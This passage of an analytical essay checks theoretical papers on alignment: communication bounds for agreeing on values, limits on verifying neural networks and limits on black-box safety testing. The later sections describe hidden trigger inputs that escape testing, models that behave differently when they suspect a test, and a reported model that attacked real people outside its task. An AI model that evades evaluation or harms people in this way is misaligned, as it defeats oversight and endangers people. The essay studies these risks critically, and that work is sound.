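Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages if the detector receives all statements, true and false, with correct labels. It flags the model if the model would produce any statement labelled false so far, so it never flags a model that never hallucinates. In the numbered example, if only the first ten statements are true, the detector flags the model as soon as it receives statement 11 with the label "false".

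Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, such as RLHF. The support is limited because their detector treats a model as sound until an expert labels a false statement that the model would produce. It does not learn to recognise new false statements. Real experts label only a small share of statements and make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled false statements a reliable detector needs and whether it could work despite wrong labels.

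## The cost of agreeing on many values

Experts who label statements for a detector give it information it lacks. People who want an AI system to share their values must also give it information. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a lower bound on how much they have to communicate before the system agrees with them, and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The argument builds on earlier theorems about how rational people come to agree.

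### How two people reach agreement

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that honest, perfectly rational people cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose two people start with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world (a common prior) and then learn different things. If their current estimates of a quantity are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, the estimates must be equal.

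Two agents may have to share their estimates before they agree. Suppose Alice and Bob win a prize if two fair coins both land heads. Alice sees only the first coin, which lands heads, and Bob sees only the second, which lands tails. Alice announces a 50% chance of winning, Bob announces 0%, and Alice then lowers her estimate to 0%. When the evidence is more complicated, reaching agreement can take many rounds.

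Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long such a conversation must last. He found that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, although he had conjectured that the length of the conversation might explain why real people disagree. Two people with a common prior can bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages of two bits each. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, that is about 200,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor. This number does not depend on how many relevant facts the two people know.

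The upper bound holds because every message sent while the agents are still likely to disagree raises the expected square of their estimates by roughly δε². The estimates never exceed 1, so this can happen only about 1/(δε²) times. The best lower bound Aaronson could prove for every possible method was much smaller, about log(1/ε) bits.

### Many agents and many objectives

Nayebi extends this setting to N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. Each agent has its own prior and some private information about the true state. The agents agree when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

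The main lower bound is that, for some objectives and priors, every method requires exchanging on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi (2025) proves this in a longer version of the paper. For each objective, every agent receives a random whole number from a range of size 2^n, and the score is the sum of these numbers divided by 2^(n+1). The proof then considers two agents and treats the other agents' numbers as known.

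Suppose one of the two agents sends t bits about its number. There are 2^t possible messages, and after each one, the other agent's estimate is close enough for at most a fraction 4ε of all the numbers. So they agree with probability at most 4ε × 2^t, and t must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/(4ε)). (The paper has 2ε instead of 4ε, which counts only half of the permitted range.) With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 4.6 bits. Nayebi adds up this minimum over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of agents and all M objectives.

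For five objectives and three agents, the total is about 69 bits. For a million objectives and 1,000 agents, it is about 2.3 trillion bits, or 285 gigabytes. The bound matters most when the bits have to come from people. Computers with a one-gigabit connection could exchange that much in under 40 minutes, but a person answering one yes-or-no question every ten seconds without a break would need over 700 years to supply one agent's share of 2.3 billion bits.

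### Adding up the pairs

The proof does not justify adding up the bits needed for each pair, because one message can serve many pairs. In the example of the random numbers, the agents can pass a running total down a line and then pass the final sum back, which takes 2(N − 1) messages. For 1,000 agents, 26 bits per message give enough precision, so each objective needs about 52,000 bits. Nayebi's sum over pairs gives 2.3 million bits.

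The example also breaks the rule that scores lie between 0 and 1, since the sum divided by 2^(n+1) can be as large as N/2. Rescaling fixes this, but then each agent's number changes the score by at most 1/N. With 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, the agents already agree before sending any messages.

Neither problem arises with two agents, so the proof does show that the cost can grow in proportion to the number of objectives. This part matters more to Nayebi's argument. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, he calls the number of values the more fundamental bottleneck, because AI systems often need to agree only with people, not with one another. For one person and one AI system, agreeing on a million unrelated objectives would require at least 4.6 million bits, which is less than a megabyte.

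### Algorithms that reach agreement

A lower bound like this sets a price for agreement and does not show that agreement is impossible. Nayebi also gives an algorithm, in which the agents first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior and then follow Aaronson's method. It takes on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The bound stays the same if agents announce only whether their estimates are high, medium or low compared with a shared reference estimate.

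The upper and lower bounds that Nayebi describes as closely matched are close only for a restricted class of methods, and only up to a polynomial term. In that class, no bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a constant factor, and the agents must build their common prior in a particular way. The lower bound then rises to the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors are. For methods in general, the bounds are far apart. With five objectives, three agents and the same ε and δ as before, the second term of the upper bound is about a trillion messages, while the lower bound is 69 bits.

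Nayebi's theorem is meant to cover agents with different priors, but such agents may never agree. Suppose a person thinks a plan has a 90% chance of being harmful, an AI system thinks the chance is 10%, and neither has any private evidence. No message can then rule out a state for either of them, so they will disagree forever. The proof assumes that as long as agents disagree, one of them will eventually learn something from the other's messages. This can fail unless they have a common prior.

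Agents with a common prior can always reach agreement with a finite amount of communication. But many disagreements about values may resemble the example of the plan, because people can share all their evidence and still want different things. The framework cannot directly represent this kind of conflict, since all its agents are estimating the same function. Arrow's theorem and related results do address it.

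### Limited computation and noisy messages

Real agents cannot calculate expectations exactly, so Nayebi also considers agents that estimate them by sampling. If an agent's estimate is near the border between two messages, a small sampling error can make it send the wrong one. Nayebi adopts Aaronson's solution, in which agents add random noise to their messages to hide such errors, and also uses the noise as a simple model of obscured intentions.

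The guaranteed running time is now exponential in D. If the agents must also be nearly indistinguishable from perfect reasoners, the guaranteed running time is enormous even without the term in D. For two agents with a common prior who only have to agree on one objective to within 1/2, and only half the time, Nayebi's formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits.

This figure is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that agreement has to take that long. Aaronson points out that two agents who ignored their evidence and both answered 1/2 would agree immediately. The method takes longer because it requires the agents' conversation to be almost indistinguishable from one between perfect reasoners, even to an observer with unlimited computing power. He called his version of the method impractical but expected that it could be improved considerably.

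Nayebi proves an exponential lower bound for methods that rely on this kind of sampling. If two agents' priors differ only about a state with probability around e^−D, finding that difference takes around e^D samples. If D is 100, that is more than 10^43. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and recommends concentrating tests on the states that matter most for safety.

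The advice is sensible, but the theorem only weakly supports the claim of inevitability. A difference of e^−D in the priors changes the expected score by at most about e^−D, so the two agents may already agree by Nayebi's definition, even if they have never noticed the rare state.

### Agreement as a definition of alignment

If the rare state is a catastrophe, people will care about it even if it barely changes an average. Nayebi answers that the objective can be any function, including a measure of extreme risk or an indicator of which action is best. This makes the framework more flexible, but someone still has to choose the right function.

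Agreement also does not imply that anyone is right. Suppose a plan is safe exactly when two random bits match, and the person knows one bit while the AI system knows the other. Each gives the plan a 50% chance of being safe, so they agree immediately, even though their combined information would settle the question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement brings accuracy under a condition called "rectangle substitutes", which roughly means that each agent's information becomes less valuable once the other's is known. The two bits violate this condition because each is useful only when the other is known.

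In other cases, people don't need full agreement. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best before someone acts. It shows that reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many bits even in games of low communication complexity. Good decisions can therefore require less communication than agreement does.

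### Should developers encode only a few values?

Nayebi repeated in a June 2026 talk that developers should "pick small objective sets to align over". These sets could be specific to a task, such as writing working code, or widely acceptable, like the small set of safety values he proposes for corrigibility. He argues more generally that developers should avoid whatever is inefficient for ideal agents, since real agents can only do worse.

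Real agents may well do worse on the same problem, but they may face an easier problem than the one in the proof, because the lower bound is a worst-case result about objectives chosen to be unrelated. The bound also grows only in proportion to M, so going from five values to fifty multiplies the minimum amount of communication by ten, which may be worthwhile. An AI system might sacrifice a value that is left out, and the theorem does not compare that harm with the extra communication needed to include the value.

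Nayebi's strongest claims about intractability concern cases with exponentially many objectives, such as one for every state. If a state consists of 300 yes-or-no facts, there are more than 10^90 states. No brain could store an independent opinion about each of them, so any person's values must have a much shorter description.

That description is useful if one message can inform many objectives. Suppose a person's scores on 1,000 objectives are all weighted averages of ten underlying numbers between 0 and 1, and the AI system has the weights. The person can send each number in six bits, or 60 bits in total, and the system can then compute every score to within 0.01. For 1,000 unrelated objectives, the lower bound is about 4,600 bits. Nayebi accepts the general point and recommends compressing objectives and designing communication methods that exploit a task's structure.

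In the longer version of the paper, Nayebi suggests making alignment easier by passing a model's output through a simpler filter, which reduces the number of states that people and the model have to agree about. It also helps if agents can sample quickly from their updated beliefs, for instance because the relevant facts are independent. A common prior helps too, but it isn't enough on its own for agents with limited computation. The proof for noisy messages requires noise whose probability changes smoothly, such as Gaussian noise.

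Nayebi adds that models trained largely on human data may start with priors close to people's. The proof of the lower bound assumes that the agents start with no information about one another's numbers, but language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text. If a model can predict a person's scores to within ε in 96% of cases, the two already meet the standard for agreement with δ = 0.05 and need no further messages.

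In an online discussion, a commenter argued that even very complex values might be almost entirely deducible from the training text, so people would only need to point the model to the right part of what it has learned. Nayebi replied that such a pointer must select one possibility from a great many, and that the lower bound applies wherever the bits are obtained. The commenter answered that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both points can be right, because Nayebi's bound counts every bit equally, while a developer can collect trillions of words of existing text far more easily than new answers from people.

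## Certifying a model by tests or proofs: two recent claims checked

Even if people and an AI system agree on how it should behave, the people will want evidence that it behaves that way. Ideally that evidence would be a certificate, a proof or set of test results establishing that the model is safe. Two papers from 2026 argue that mathematics limits what such certificates can achieve. We can also use the six steps for building a transfer to check an existing one, and when we do, we find that both papers prove less than they claim.

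### Agarwal's two theorems

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) gives every AI system an alignment score and calls a system aligned if its score is high enough. A verifier takes a system and outputs "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

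The first theorem is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. Agarwal derives this for feedforward networks from the NP-hardness of checking neural networks, assuming P ≠ NP. For architectures that can run any program, Rice's theorem implies that no verifier is both sound and complete, however long it runs.

The second theorem states that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. A tractable verifier has time to test only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will behave exactly like an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal combines the theorems into a "trilemma", in which a verifier can have any two of the three properties but not all three.

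Both theorems have the same conclusion, that no verifier has all three properties, so either would be enough for the trilemma. They differ only in their assumptions and proofs.

### From logic puzzles to neural networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved the hardness result for feedforward networks built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The hard problem is deciding whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range.

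Their reduction starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with OR, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes the negation of x as 1 − x. For a clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

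which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum over all clauses. With n clauses, it reaches n exactly when some assignment makes every clause true, so a fast method for checking networks would also solve 3-SAT. The reduction goes in the right direction.

But the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. This does not work, because x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. If every input is 0.5, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, and the network counts every clause as true even when no assignment satisfies the formula. Requiring the result to be exactly ε repairs the reduction, since only x = 0 and x = 1 give ε.

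*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixed flaws in this part of the proof and in the argument that the problem is in NP. It also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Agarwal cites only the original proof, but the hardness result is correct.

Agarwal's version of the theorem is too broad. It is supposed to cover "any non-trivial alignment property", as Rice's theorem does for programs. But some networks output at least 0.5 when all their inputs are 0 and others don't, so this property is non-trivial, and anyone can check it by running the network once. The reduction shows only that some properties are hard to check.

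The paper also attributes the difficulty to "open-ended or unbounded" input domains. But the inputs in Katz and colleagues' reduction lie between 0 and 1, so bounding the domain does not by itself make exact checking easy.

Agarwal acknowledges that the undecidability half, which uses Rice's theorem, does not apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For these models Agarwal relies on the NP-hardness result, but that result concerns feedforward networks rather than the transformers that most language models use.

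### Tests that do not read the model

The proof of the second theorem assumes that the verifier only runs the system on chosen inputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters.

The paper's running example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal compares thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06, places every test outside the interval between them, and concludes that no finite set of tests can tell the two classifiers apart. But a verifier could read θ directly, or run one test at x = 0.05, where the first classifier outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. If thresholds have at most six decimal places, a single test at x = 0.050001 correctly determines whether each classifier in the family is aligned.

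Agarwal also derives a minimum share of aligned systems that any verifier with n tests must reject. The proof changes the threshold for alignment after the verifier has chosen its tests, but a real verifier would know what counts as aligned.

If verifiers may read parameters, the second theorem would imply that P ≠ NP, which its short proof does not establish. The property that a ReLU network's output is at least 0.5 on every input between 0 and 1 meets Agarwal's assumptions, because a network could violate it at inputs between any finite set of tests. But if P = NP, a verifier could read the weights and decide this property in polynomial time without error. Agarwal is therefore wrong to say that this barrier would remain if P = NP.

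The theorem is correct for verifiers that see only outputs, if its assumption holds for systems small enough for the verifier's budget of tests. But it then comes close to restating its premise that no finite set of inputs can determine whether a system is aligned.

### The title and the result

Agarwal illustrates the trilemma with a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. Interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method that computes a range of possible values for each unit, certified the property on up to 49% of the square but not on 64% or more.

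This shows a weakness of the method more than a barrier. Interval bound propagation ignores how values depend on one another, so if x is between 0 and 1, it can only bound x − x between −1 and 1. An exact check would be easy here. The 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each, so its lowest output must be at a corner of one of them. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may violate the property, in which case refusing to certify the whole square was correct.

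*No Certificate for Alignment* correctly shows only that no fast algorithm can check every linear property of every ReLU network unless P = NP, and that finitely many outputs cannot prove a claim about all inputs. These results do not support its title, because an individual model may still have a certificate. For example, a network that gives the same harmless answer to every input is easy to certify.

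Complexity theory suggests a more precise version of the title. Finding an input that violates a property is NP-complete, so every unsafe network has a short proof of this, namely the bad input. Showing that no such input exists is coNP-complete, although Agarwal calls it NP-complete. If NP ≠ coNP, as most theorists believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

Großmann's November 2026 position paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both of Agarwal's theorems. It keeps the important qualification that these are "general worst-case results" and do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify, but it omits the concession about deployed language models.

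Großmann argues that worst-case analysis is still appropriate because a guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases. A guarantee for one model must cover that model's rare inputs, but the method that produced it need not work on every other model. These theorems rule out a method that works on all models.

### A trigger that is rare in testing

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) asks how well testers can estimate a model's risk if they see only its outputs. The model behaves like a safe one except on "trigger" inputs, which make up at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of inputs in real use. Risk is the model's average loss in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others.

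The proof applies the two-point method to a safe model and a model with the trigger:

1. The risks of the two models differ by at least δL.
2. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of m random tests contains the trigger, and the results then look the same for both models.
3. Whatever estimate the testers give in that case, its distances from the two true risks add up to at least δL. The average error over the two models is therefore at least half of that.

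The expected error is therefore at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the models. Srivastava's bound is half as large, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, because Srivastava counts only errors that put the estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint. When mε is at most 1/6, Srivastava simplifies this bound to 5δL/24.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test inputs and the testers run 10,000 random tests. The probability that they miss it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%. Suppose also that the trigger appears in 20% of real inputs and always causes a loss of 1, while other inputs cause no loss. The true risk is then either 0 or 0.2. Srivastava's bound implies an expected error of at least 0.045, and the sharper version implies at least 0.09. The testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger.

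The result depends on the gap between δ and ε. If the trigger were as rare in real use as in testing, the bound would be below 0.000003. If testers could draw inputs from real use, 14 tests would give them a 95% chance of seeing the trigger.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested little in snow and is bought by someone in a snowy region. The developers know about snow, so they can fix this by testing in it. They cannot as easily test in a context that nobody has thought of, or in one defined as not being a test.

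### Testers who choose their inputs

A second theorem covers adaptive testers, who choose each input after seeing the earlier results. Srivastava makes the trigger set random, so that every new input has probability ε of being a trigger however the testers choose it. Their expected error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is at least 7εL/32 when mε is at most 1/8.

This bound is far weaker than the passive one because it contains ε in place of δ. In the example, it is about two in a million, roughly 20,000 times smaller. A random trigger set is, on average, as rare in real use as in testing, so testers who missed it entirely would usually misjudge the risk only slightly. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents its results as showing that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk.

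To restore the gap, Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function f, which is hard to invert without a secret key. Each input is a pair (x, π) of n-bit strings and is a trigger if f(π) = x. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use has the key and computes a matching π for every x, so δ is 1. A random test input is a trigger with probability 2^−n. The testers can neither compute nor invert f, and Srivastava concludes that no efficient tester can do noticeably better than guessing.

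The proof has a gap because it covers three ways testers might find a trigger but does not turn every successful tester into a method for inverting f. A function can be hard to invert on random values and still have f(0) = 0, in which case testers could find a trigger by trying (0, 0).

The conclusion holds without cryptography. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a random 128-bit password, and every input in real use contains it. Testers who don't know the password would have about a 3 in 10^27 chance of finding it in a trillion guesses. This example relies on no unproved assumption, but someone has to plant the password in the model and then supply it in the inputs.

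### A sample size for testers with a probe

Srivastava also considers testers who can look inside the model with a probe that detects whether the trigger is active. If the probe is right on a share α₁ of triggers and a share α₀ of other inputs, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. The paper's theorem says that

(18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from real use, and as many from testing, are enough to estimate the risk to within r with probability at least 1 − η. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, with r = 0.01 and η = 0.05, that is about 1.5 million samples of each.

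But testers who have inputs from real use and can score the model's answers do not need a probe. They can run the model on those inputs and average the losses. About 18,400 samples would be enough, by the same inequality Srivastava uses.

The probe-based estimate is also wrong in general, even with unlimited data. It estimates the loss on triggers from the test inputs that the probe flags. When only one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, nearly all the flagged inputs are false alarms, and the paper's correction does not account for this. In the example, the formula gives a risk of about 0.001% when the true risk is 20%. Other ways of using a model's internals may still work, but this theorem does not support them.

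### Models that suspect a test

Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds do not show that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The most worrying candidate for a naturally arising trigger is a model's judgement that it is not being tested. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports Anthropic's measurements. In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, interpretability tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

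This gives testers a reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests will continue in real use, but it does not show that the model behaves better because it suspects a test. As cheema objects, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Testers would get better evidence by comparing pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the model believes they are real.

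The figure also does not fit the theorem's assumption that the trigger is extremely rare. If the model misbehaved only when awareness of a test was not shaping its choices, the trigger would be present in 57% of the audits, and ten audits would almost certainly include at least one with the trigger. But the true share could be much lower, because the tools may miss some of the model's awareness. Testers would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

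A model that suspects it is in a simulation is not always more careful. In July 2026, during one of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

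Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts as a separate risk. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Developers therefore take Srivastava's scenario seriously, but nobody has measured the ε and δ that the theorem needs.

### Certificates that are still available

Exact proofs are possible for a bounded set of inputs and a precise property. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

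Each ReLU is either on or off, and once we know which are on, the network is linear and easy to check. Ten ReLUs have only 1,024 combinations, and Sälzer and Lange prove that checking takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. With 300 there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, but Katz and colleagues' method could skip most of them. Such proofs are much harder to obtain for a large language model, partly because nobody has a formula for harmful text. Agarwal adds that making sure the bounded set of inputs covers those the system will receive can be harder than the verification itself.

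Statistical guarantees need no access to the model's weights. If a model passes 300,000 independent tests drawn from real use without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses. Two limits apply:

- **Scale.** Großmann points out that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. At one in 100,000, a billion uses would produce 10,000.
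- **Changes in use.** If 1% of real inputs are of a kind missing from the sample, the true failure rate could be a full percentage point higher.

Monitoring a model after release helps with the second problem, because it covers real inputs as they arrive and can stop some harmful actions. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before release, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

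Both papers' limits on testing assume that testers see only a model's outputs. That assumption no longer holds when testers can inspect the model's internals. Someone who reads the password-protected model's code could find the comparison with the stored password, unless the designer had obfuscated it. Katz and colleagues' proofs also depend on this access, since their method works directly from a network's weights.
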